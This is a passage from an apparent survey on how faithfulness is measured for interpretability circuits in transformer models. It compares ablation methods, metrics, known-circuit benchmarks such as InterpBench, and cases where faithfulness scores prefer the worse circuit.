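Suppose the model gives "Mary" 70%, "John" 2% and all other tokens 28%, while the circuit gives them 35%, 1% and 64%. "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit has a faithfulness of 1 by that measure. The KL divergence is about 0.27 (if the other tokens keep their relative proportions), because the circuit is much less certain that a name comes next. KL divergence is low only when the circuit closely matches all of the model's predictions, including those that have little to do with the task. A circuit that outperforms the model therefore also gets a worse score.

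A divergence score means little by itself. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits for a copying task had divergences between 0.21 and 0.71. The share of the model's accuracy that a circuit keeps is easier to interpret, and for these circuits it was at least 80% in all but the smallest of the five models.

Answer agreement, a simpler measure, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model choose the same answer from a list of candidates. Unlike accuracy, it counts a match when both choose the same wrong answer. It doesn't depend on how far the chosen answer outscores the other candidates.

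High agreement can be uninformative if the model rarely makes mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used an IOI test set on which GPT-2 small was wrong for only 225 of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. They therefore measure agreement separately on the model's right and wrong answers. Under mean ablation, the human-found IOI circuit matched 99.5% of the right answers but only 15.2% of the wrong ones. Its faithfulness by logit difference was 0.956, a high score that did not reveal this mismatch.

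On IOI, the gap persisted when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on which the model was about equally undecided. The gap there is therefore not fully explained by errors being close calls that any small disturbance would flip.

### Scores across circuit sizes

If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, MIB's two area measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

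CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes and join the points with straight lines. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be 1.5, better than a perfect copy's 1.0, but its CMD would be 0.5, much worse than the copy's 0. Mueller and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that promote a behaviour, and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

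A method's CPR and CMD may describe different circuits, so a high CPR and a low CMD do not necessarily mean that one circuit is both very strong and very close to the model. For IOI on Gemma-2, Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for EAP-IG. A single curve cannot produce both numbers, because if the area under it is 3.20, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20. The same edge scores must have produced two series of circuits, presumably one that favours edges with positive scores and one that ranks edges by absolute score.

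*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying edges that work against the behaviour. Such a method includes these edges in its small circuits, which lowers f and raises CMD. This is a fair objection to using CMD to test how well a method ranks edges. But CMD still seems right as a description of the circuits, since a small circuit with too many opposing edges does behave differently from the model.

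Very small circuits hardly affect either area, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) supplements the two measures with scores that give small circuits more weight. For a claim about one circuit, the faithfulness at that circuit's size is more relevant than any of these summaries.

### Six choices in an ablation test

All of these metrics require an ablation, and Miller and colleagues identify six choices in how to carry it out: the granularity of the graph, the type of component ablated, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether to ablate the circuit or its complement. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

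Granularity determines what counts as a node. Most studies use whole attention heads and MLPs, but a node can also be an entire layer, a single neuron or a learned feature. The type of component determines whether the researcher cuts nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output. Cutting paths is the most precise, but it is often infeasible because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

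The replacement value can be zero, an average, an activation from another prompt, or an activation computed after adding random noise to the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

An example from Pythia-2.8B shows how much the value can matter. The task is to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Miller and colleagues found that mean-ablating the whole model leaves it right about a third of the time, as one would expect from guessing. Patching the whole model from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport leaves it right 0% of the time, because the patch supplies a particular wrong answer. A circuit that earlier researchers had found for this task also scored 0% under patching, and far more under mean ablation. (Those researchers wanted to locate where the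 model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the 0% does not refute them.)

Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation and patching to yield similar results. Zhang and colleagues tested several IOI circuits both ways and found large differences:

| IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Mean ablation | Patching from ABC prompts | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-found, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
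| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Edge Pruning (a trained mask), 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |

The largest circuit's scores vary least, perhaps because it leaves less of the model to replace. The Edge Pruning circuits have the scores furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under patching, so the choice of replacement value can affect which circuit looks best.

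Patching gives lower scores than mean ablation throughout this table, but it is not always the harsher test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the average accuracy of the copying circuits ranged from 42% to 96% across models under patching, and from 14% to 68% under mean ablation. The researchers found these circuits with patching, which probably raised the circuits' accuracy when patching was also the test. MIB, which also tests circuits with patching, shows a similar effect. EAP's CMD for IOI on GPT-2 small is 0.03 when EAP's scores estimate the effects of patching, but 0.29 when they estimate those of mean ablation.

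Mean ablation also requires choosing a set of prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used about seven ABC prompts per template for IOI. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness rises steadily as the average covers more prompts.

Some circuits include a component only at certain token positions. A test can keep the component at only those positions or at every position. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit consistently scored lower when they kept its components at every position. A circuit for completing Python documentation scored lower when they kept only the specified positions, which suggests that the model's computation at the positions left out is important for that task.

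### Four tests with the same circuit

The last two choices, the direction and the set, combine into four different tests:

| Run the model on | Replace activations in | With values from | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | The complement | Corrupted run | The behaviour survives |
| Clean prompt | The circuit | Corrupted run | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted prompt | The circuit | Clean run | The behaviour returns |
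| Corrupted prompt | The complement | Clean run | The behaviour stays absent |

The first row shows the test described at the start of this section. Miller and colleagues point out that the test in the third row, though it looks equivalent, lets clean information reach the circuit through edges outside it.

This can make the third test trivial to pass. For example, a circuit could consist only of the 157 edges into the output of GPT-2 small, less than half a percent of the graph. If all 157 carry values saved from the clean run, the output node receives exactly what it would on the clean prompt, and the circuit scores a perfect 1. In the first test, the nodes that send these values receive only corrupted input, so the same circuit scores about 0 on IOI.

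Studies still use the restoring direction. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes patching clean values along the circuit's edges into the corrupted run, and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues also aimed for 85%, but they ablated the edges outside the circuit on clean prompts, so the two thresholds are not comparable.

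The test in the second row of the table checks whether the model depends on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* calls this measure "kill". Kill reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every component in the study. A circuit can have high faithfulness and low kill if other parts of the model can compensate for its removal.

### The IOI circuit tested again

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. That test leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including connections that are not part of the circuit.

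When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the average rose from 87% to close to 150%, so the extra connections must have reduced the logit difference on balance. Since 150% is further than 87% from 100%, the score that would match the full model, Wang and colleagues described a less faithful circuit than the one they tested.

The results also varied widely between prompts. Under node ablation, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can result from large errors in both directions. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave …") than when it came second. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average, and argue that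 a good circuit's scores should vary little between prompts.

### Why the order of averaging matters

There are two ways to turn results from many prompts into one percentage. Consider two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |

The circuit halves the logit difference on one prompt, from 4 to 2, and triples it on the other, from 0.5 to 1.5. The ratio of means averages the logit differences first and then divides, which gives (2 + 1.5) / (4 + 0.5), or 78%. The mean of ratios divides first and then averages the percentages, which gives (50% + 300%) / 2, or 175%. The circuit looks somewhat too weak by the first method and much too strong by the second.

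The ratio of means weights each prompt in proportion to the model's logit difference, so here prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, but a prompt where the model's logit difference is close to zero can produce a very large percentage. If the model gives the wrong name a higher logit, the denominator is negative, and a circuit that gives the correct name the higher logit gets a negative score.

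Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. Miller and colleagues recalculated the IOI result as a mean of ratios and got substantially higher percentages. Hanna and Mueller also used the mean of ratios, so a few small denominators may account for part of their score of 3.48.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other texts, also averages over individual prompts. It skips pairs whose gap is below 0.05 and records how many it skipped. This removes the worst cases, but small gaps above the cutoff can still inflate errors. For example, if the circuit is off by 0.6 on a pair with a gap of 0.06, its percentage for that pair is off by 1,000 points.

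The ratio of means is safer as a headline number because it can't be dominated by one prompt with no clear model preference between answers. It can still hide large differences between prompts, so it should be reported with a measure of spread.

### Selected edges, or everything a node sends

An edge circuit can also get an inflated score if the test keeps more edges than the method selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node that sends at least one selected edge.

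When a circuit is small, source-level evaluation can end up testing a much larger one. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, and the average node has about 207. If a circuit's 200 edges start from 50 typical nodes, source-level evaluation keeps about 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the graph. A score reported for the 200-edge circuit would then come from a circuit about 50 times as large.

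*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the effect on a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using prompts made of common or rare words, to learn whether the resulting circuits differ in substance as well as in structure. For each model, they then took the edges that appeared under all conditions and evaluated this shared core both ways. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, Pythia-1.4B, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%.

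The 85 points apply to this shared core, which is only part of each circuit that ACDC found. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88% accuracy at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points on average. The inflation is largest when a set of edges includes the right nodes but lacks many of the connections between them, as could easily happen with a very small circuit found by edge attribution.

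Extra edges can raise or lower the score. They raised accuracy on the copying task but lowered the logit difference in the IOI circuit, where some of them apparently worked against the correct answer. No standard correction can therefore convert a source-level score into an edge-level one.

### What a paper has to state beside the score

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit. The toy transformer that outputs the proportion of "x" characters illustrates this. The choice of ablation also affects how well search methods appear to work. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on this transformer and another one built from a known program, and none of the methods fully recovered the supposedly correct circuit. But the methods searched with patching, while that circuit contained the edges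 needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under patching as the correct answer, and made all three methods work with edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The score also depends on the corrupted prompt, as the Colosseum example showed. Mueller and colleagues note that if the corrupted IOI prompt contains a random new name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object.

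Some choices are still better than others. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should ablate edges when testing a circuit defined by edges, and take positions into account when the circuit is defined at specific positions. The choice between zero and mean ablation depends on whether predicting a name at all counts as part of the task. The choice between mean ablation and patching is less clear, because both are reasonable ways to test an IOI circuit. Yet the human-found circuit scores 0.956 with one and 0.644 with the other. A claim that a circuit is faithful is more convincing if it holds under both.

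A paper should therefore describe the test in enough detail for readers to reconstruct it. For an invented circuit, the description could read: "The circuit has 200 edges of GPT-2 small, with separate query, key and value inputs and no distinction between positions. We ran 1,000 clean IOI prompts and patched every edge outside the circuit from a prompt with a third name in place of the repeated one. Faithfulness is 0.85 as a ratio of mean logit differences, with a corrupted baseline of 0.1. For the middle half of the prompts, per-prompt faithfulness is between 0.6 and 1.1. Under mean ablation over 500 ABC prompts, faithfulness is 0.93."

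A paper whose main result is the size of a circuit also has to justify its faithfulness target. Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 small, an ordinary one and one trained to withstand hostile changes. The ordinary version had the smaller IOI circuit at a target of 70%, the two were tied at 80% and 85%, and the specially trained version had the smaller circuit at 90%. A study that reported only one of these targets could have concluded that either model has the simpler circuit or that the two are tied, depending on the target it chose.

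## Can a faithfulness score prefer the worse circuit?

If two circuits have the same number of edges and were evaluated with the same test, the natural choice is the one with higher faithfulness. Checking whether that choice is right requires another way to tell which circuit is better. Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so some researchers have built models whose circuits they know in advance.

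### Models with a known circuit

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The toy transformer that outputs the proportion of "x" characters came from this compiler. Its program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. It works on each position separately, so it becomes an MLP. The other two lines average these marks over the current position and all earlier ones, so together they become an attention head. On the input "x a c x", the model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

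In a compiled model, each variable has its own dimensions of the residual stream and most of the weights are zero, whereas trained models pack many features into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream, but this sometimes changed the computation. After compression, a model compiled to sort numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but it apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity instead of using a separate dimension for each position. The original program no longer described the model exactly, although the outputs barely showed this.

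Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, instead train transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They assign each part of the circuit to a head or MLP of a new transformer, then train for three things at once:

- The model should give the right answers.
- Patching an assigned component should change the output just as replacing the matching variable changes the output of the known program.
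- Patching an unassigned component should change nothing.

Without the last requirement, the trained models also used unassigned components to compute their answers. Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 have circuits that come from Tracr programs, and the other has a simplified IOI circuit.

These models resemble naturally trained ones much more than compiled models do. For one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions in one MLP. The divergence from a naturally trained model was 6.87 for the Tracr-compiled model and 0.16 for theirs. But their models are tiny, and each performs a single task.

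The known circuit does not fully describe these models either. Training penalises an unassigned component only if patching it changes the answer, so the component can still add a constant that the rest of the model relies on. In one model, zeroing the typical unassigned component changed the output on 75% of inputs. Mean-ablating all the unassigned components together cut accuracy to 63% on the worst-affected classification task. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

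### Two scores for circuits of equal size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten InterpBench models and four tasks for which people had already worked out a circuit in a trained model. The tasks are IOI, Greater-Than, and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym) on GPT-2 small, and Docstring (the Python documentation task) on a four-layer model.

The variants for each task were made from its reference circuit by removing some edges and adding the same number from outside the circuit. For the Acronym task, whole heads were swapped instead. The swaps ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random variants at each level. All variants of a circuit are the same size, so none can score higher by being bigger. No search method was involved, so any preference for a worse circuit must come from the evaluation.

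Each circuit then received two scores. Faithfulness F is the negative of the average KL divergence from the model on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Held-out agreement Q is answer agreement on 100 other prompts, the kind of measure that Zhang and colleagues used to study errors. For Greater-Than, Q instead counts any year that is late enough.

Q always uses patching, with replacement activations from three other prompts in turn. F can use patching, mean ablation or zero ablation. Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. The faithfulness score misranks the pair if

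Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

Q falls as the edits destroy more of the reference circuit, which is some reason to trust it. On IOI, Q is 99.0% for the reference and averages 94.7% for variants with 5% of their edges replaced, 66.2% for those with 20% replaced, and 47.7% for those with 75% replaced.

### How often the score gets it wrong

These are the results for pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks with trained models:

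| Task | Size of reference | Q of reference | Misranked, patching | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.0% | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 235 edges | 99.7% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 24 edges | 34.0% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 8 heads | 87.7% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the ten InterpBench tasks, patching misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs.

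The most striking result is for Greater-Than under zero ablation, where 26 of the 30 variants with half their edges replaced had higher faithfulness than the reference. The average Q of those 30 variants was 55.7%, compared with 99.7% for the reference, so a researcher choosing by faithfulness would usually have picked a badly damaged circuit over an almost perfect one.

Random edits produce many circuits that no sensible method would return. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. Each method ran 30 times per task, with 100 search prompts per run, and returned circuits of the same size as the reference. On the four trained-model tasks, F with patching misranked these shares of the pairs from the same method:

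| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of Q in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

These percentages include pairs with equal Q, which cannot be misranked and make up about 15% of the total. Among the remaining pairs, the worse circuit scored better 21% of the time under patching, 33% under mean ablation and 49% under zero ablation. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so faithfulness under zero ablation was practically useless for choosing between these circuits, at least if Q is the right measure. Faithfulness under patching was informative but far from reliable.

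Changing the metric did not help much. With patching, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs, the difference in probabilities 17.6%, and the logit difference 16.4%. Geng and colleagues then counted how often all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher, treating each pair under each ablation as one comparison. This happened in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between search results, and the loss was at least 5 points in 144 of those cases. Among the edited circuits, it happened in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons, and the loss was at least 5 points in 2,378 of those cases.

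So agreement between the metrics doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring circuit is better. All three metrics come from the same patched runs, so an ablation that breaks a good circuit is likely to hurt all three scores. The logit difference also keeps rising as a circuit favours the correct answer more strongly, even on prompts the model gets wrong, whereas Q is higher when the circuit repeats the model's error.

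### Many of the differences are tiny

For the search results under patching, the median loss in a misranked pair was 0.67 points. On a task with one answer per prompt, Q is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Another hundred prompts could easily reverse the order of two such circuits by Q, and the faithfulness score's ranking would then be correct. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more.

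The high rate for EAP-IG matters less than it may seem, because its circuits averaged 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than and so often differed very little.

Some of the failures are too large to be explained by two or three unlucky answers. Under zero ablation, 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs of search results differed by at least 5 points. Even under patching, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits differed by that much.

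### Is Q a better judge than F?

Q and F can disagree when the model is nearly undecided. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, while another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit's KL divergence from the model is only about 0.002, but it fails on Q because its answer is "John". The second passes with a divergence of about 0.77. If this happened on many prompts, F would rank the first circuit higher and Q the second, and Q would not obviously be right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer. Some of what they count as misranking may therefore be a disagreement about what a good circuit should preserve.

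Q can also be high for a circuit that hardly works. In one InterpBench task, the model returns the last element of a sequence and fills the other positions with zeros. Nine positions are scored, so a circuit that outputs only zeros would agree with the model at least 89% of the time. This is probably why variants with three quarters of their edges replaced still averaged 90.2%.

A more basic difficulty is that Q also comes from an intervention. Where F uses zero ablation and Q uses patching, a misranking means that the two ablations rank the circuits differently. Miller and colleagues would say that the two ablations define different tasks. If Q had used zero ablation and F had used patching, the same differences would have counted as misrankings by patching.

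Geng and colleagues defend the choice by noting that the known InterpBench circuits score 97.3% to 100% on Q. But these models were trained with patching. Training for the ten models in question patched about half of the unassigned components at once, which is close to what a researcher does when testing a circuit. A high Q for the known circuits is therefore nearly guaranteed, and it doesn't show that patching is the right test for a model trained without it. If unassigned components supply constants, one would also expect the very high misranking rates under zero ablation on some of these tasks (70% on two of them).

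Researchers can't avoid the problem by measuring Q without an intervention, because the unaltered model always matches itself, whatever the circuit. The most convincing evidence of misranking is therefore the pairs with large differences in Q when both scores use patching, since the choice of ablation cannot explain those. Such pairs exist, though there are far fewer than the headline rates suggest.

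### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to what they call context distortion. Nodes in the circuit recompute their outputs from partly ablated inputs, so a faithfulness test measures how the circuit works under these altered conditions, which may affect one circuit less than another.

Suppose a head passes on the right name only if its total input exceeds 1. In the normal model, edges in the circuit supply 0.8 and edges outside it supply 0.5 on every prompt, for a total of 1.3. Zero ablation leaves only 0.8, so the head no longer passes on the name and the circuit gets a very low score. Mean ablation restores the 0.5, and the circuit does well again. Another circuit that makes more mistakes but doesn't need the 0.5 would score higher than the first under zero ablation and lower under mean ablation. Patching would also keep the 0.5 in this example, but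 it too can distort the context if the outside input varies from prompt to prompt.

To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs from the search results and restored part of the normal context:

1. They saved the values that the excluded edges carry when the unaltered model runs on the same prompt.
2. They grouped these edges by the node that receives them and chose a random set of groups.
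3. They put the saved values back on those edges wherever a circuit excluded them, left the rest of the ablation in place, and recalculated F for both circuits.
4. If F now preferred the better circuit on the validation prompts, they checked whether the same restoration also worked on the held-out prompts.

They tried ten random sets at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. The success rate was similar for all three ablations: 49 of 50 cases for patching, 23 of 25 for mean ablation and 24 of 25 for zero ablation. In 60 cases, a set of about 5% was enough, which typically meant restoring the edges into a single node.

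The 96% is less impressive because each case allowed up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. If each restoration were equally likely to put either circuit ahead, ten attempts would find a reversal on the validation prompts 99.9% of the time. Checking the held-out prompts rules out restorations that worked only by luck on particular prompts, but not ones that consistently favour one circuit for some unrelated reason.

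A useful control would be to run the same search on pairs that F ranks correctly. If restoration could make 96% of those rankings wrong, the experiment would show only that rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues say they did not run matched random controls.

Besides repairing the context, the restored edges carry information about the clean prompt that both circuits might be unable to compute by themselves. With 80% of the groups restored, both circuits get a lot of help from the rest of the model. Geng and colleagues accept this, and present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better way of scoring circuits.

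The 100 cases are also not a random sample. Geng and colleagues required a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points and a misranking on both sets of prompts, and they balanced the cases across tasks, methods and ablations. The average difference was 3.36 points, but four Acronym pairs with differences of more than 20 points account for nearly half of that average. More than half of the pairs differed by less than 1.3 points. The experiment shows that the values on a few excluded edges can decide which circuit looks more faithful, but it doesn't measure what share of all misrankings come from context distortion.

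### Near-perfect agreement is not recovery

EAP-IG's circuits for the InterpBench models averaged between 99.7% and 100% on Q for all ten tasks. On a task that involves scaling a sequence by its largest element, EAP-IG averaged 100%, while plain EAP averaged only 25.8%. EAP-IG's results are an achievement because most circuits of the same size fail. On eight of the nine tasks where Geng and colleagues could replace three quarters of the known circuit's edges, the resulting variants averaged 11% or less.

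Q can't establish that EAP-IG found the known circuits. In the sequence-reversal task, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits, each with 177 edges, and their average Q was 100.00%. The known circuit scored 97.78%. If one of the 30 had been the known circuit, the average would have been at most 99.93%, so none of them was. Anyone choosing by Q would have ranked all 30 above the known circuit.

The differences might still be harmless. InterpBench lists only 14 edges for this circuit. Geng and colleagues expanded the list to 177 by keeping every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, because the benchmark's test keeps whole nodes. For another task, 30 listed edges became 587. Many of the added edges probably don't affect the answer, so a search method could swap them for others and still include the whole mechanism. It would help to know how many of the 14 listed edges each EAP-IG circuit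 contains, but Geng and colleagues report agreement between answers rather than overlap between edges.

Mueller and colleagues note that when the true circuit is known, researchers can directly measure how many of its edges a method finds and how many of the edges it returns belong to that circuit. Gupta and colleagues ran an edge-ranking test like MIB's on 16 other InterpBench models. They found no statistically significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC, but plain EAP did much worse. They suspect this was because the gradients in these models are very small. A good ranking on this test is better evidence of recovery than Q, but it does not mean that the top edges are exactly the right ones.

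*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains why matching outputs can mislead. A circuit may give the same output as the model on a single prompt while computing a very different function, just as two curves can cross at one point. Adding correct edges can worsen the match on that prompt while bringing the circuit's overall function closer to the model's. A circuit is much less likely to match the model on a hundred varied prompts by accident, but the compressed sorting model shows that the computation can change even when the outputs remain nearly perfect.

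For ordinary language models, *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to search for circuits, proposes checking how much of a published circuit the search recovers. People found the published circuit without optimising the score that guides the search, so a match is some evidence that the search has not merely exploited that score. But published circuits are imperfect references. Gupta and colleagues found that some nodes outside the human-found IOI circuit affect GPT-2 small's answers more than some nodes inside it. The Docstring circuit is a worse reference, since a method that recovered exactly its 24 edges would match only 34% of the model's answers in Geng and colleagues' test.

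## What does a circuit of very few edges leave out?

A circuit with 1% of a model's edges can reproduce almost all of a behaviour partly because a patching test preserves much of what the full model computes. The test replaces the values on edges outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. These still contain everything the corrupted prompt has in common with the clean one, so the circuit only has to supply what differs between them.

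### What the two prompts share

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". As with the Colosseum prompts, this finds only the components that respond differently to the two names. It misses those that detect a political leader or make the model answer with a country, though the model may still need them to answer "Germany".

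In the IOI task, if the corrupted prompt changes the second "John" in "John and Mary … John" to "Mary", a name still repeats, so a component that only detects repetition does not show up. Changing it to "Alice" removes the repetition and exposes the component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these for exploring a model, but to confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly processes.

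In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between each edge's clean vector and its patched replacement on IOI in GPT-2 small. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The average was 0.996 for patching from a corrupted prompt, 0.943 for mean ablation, and 0.597 for patching from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that patched edges may still carry a lot of information about the task. That is plausible for information such as "a name comes next". But patched edges don't necessarily carry information about which name is right, since the small part of the vector that changes may be the only part that depends on it.

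*All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows how much the replacement can affect circuit size. The researchers ran ACDC on IOI with the same threshold for dropping an edge under two kinds of ablation. These are averages over runs that went through the attention heads in different orders:

| Ablation | Edges in the circuit | Share of all edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching from another prompt | 353 | 1.1% | 90.8% |
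| Zero ablation | 2,195 | 6.8% | 87.5% |

Under zero ablation, the circuit needs 2,195 edges instead of 353 because it also has to supply what the prompts share. Some of the extra edges may only provide constants that later components rely on, so neither number is the circuit's true size.

A circuit found with patching can fail completely under zero ablation. Yu and colleagues took an IOI circuit that ACDC had found with patching, containing 2.45% of the edges, and set all other edges to zero. The circuit then ranked the right name above the wrong one 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. They therefore regard patching as too lenient, but the two tests support different claims. A circuit that passes with patching accounts for the difference between two prompts, while one that passes with zero ablation can do the task without the other edges. A very small circuit found with patching usually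 supports only the first claim.

### Three edges that find the right name

Some very small circuits do pass under zero ablation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that consists of a single chain of three edges:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output

MLP 0 is the MLP in the first layer, and head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. With every other edge set to zero, this chain gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

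The researchers first ran a search 20 times, penalising edges it had already used, and got circuits of about 930 edges each with very little overlap. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, and those 11 alone had an accuracy above 90%. Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, few enough to search exhaustively, and the smallest subset that still worked was the chain of three.

Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, meaning that it lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to. It normally attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer, so it is surprising that this chain works at all.

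The head probably behaves this way because it attends to different words when the rest of the model is missing. Its query and key inputs receive only zeros, so its attention can't depend on the words and spreads evenly over the prompt. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to would lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary", leaving "Mary" ahead. It would make mistakes when it suppresses one name much more strongly than the other.

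Wang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They multiplied the model's representation of a name just after MLP 0 by the head's value and output weights, which is close to what the chain does. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

If this is right, the chain solves IOI by counting names, using a head that lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model. The three edges are sufficient for most prompts, but they are a poor account of how GPT-2 small does the task.

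### Sufficient, necessary and complete

A set of edges can be sufficient for a task without being necessary for it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also tests necessity, by removing the same edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
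| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is necessary, but removing any two makes the model fail. The researchers describe 31% accuracy as close to chance, but guessing between two names would be right half the time. A model at 31% therefore still distinguishes the names and usually picks the wrong one.

The drop to 31% does not show that the model relies on this chain. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so any additional damage from removing a second must come from other routes that use the same edges. It's hard to see what those routes could be. For example, the last two edges both belong to head 10.7, which works against the right answer, so losing part of it seems unlikely to make the model collapse. These figures need to be replicated independently.

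Whether the three edges are necessary as a group also depends on how broadly the task is defined. When all three were forbidden, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full IOI task. But when the researchers split the prompts by which name comes first and searched each half separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three.

The chain also has no component that detects the repeated name, and none of the name movers that normally copy "Mary" to the output. A researcher who had only this circuit would know one way GPT-2 small's weights can produce the answer, but would miss most of the computation that Wang and colleagues describe.

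### Redundant edges can look useless

A set of edges is often sufficient for a result without being necessary, because the model has more than one way to produce it. Suppose a node outputs max(a, b), where a and b arrive along separate edges, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so each has a patching effect of zero, but patching both changes the output to 0. A search that scores each edge separately would discard both.

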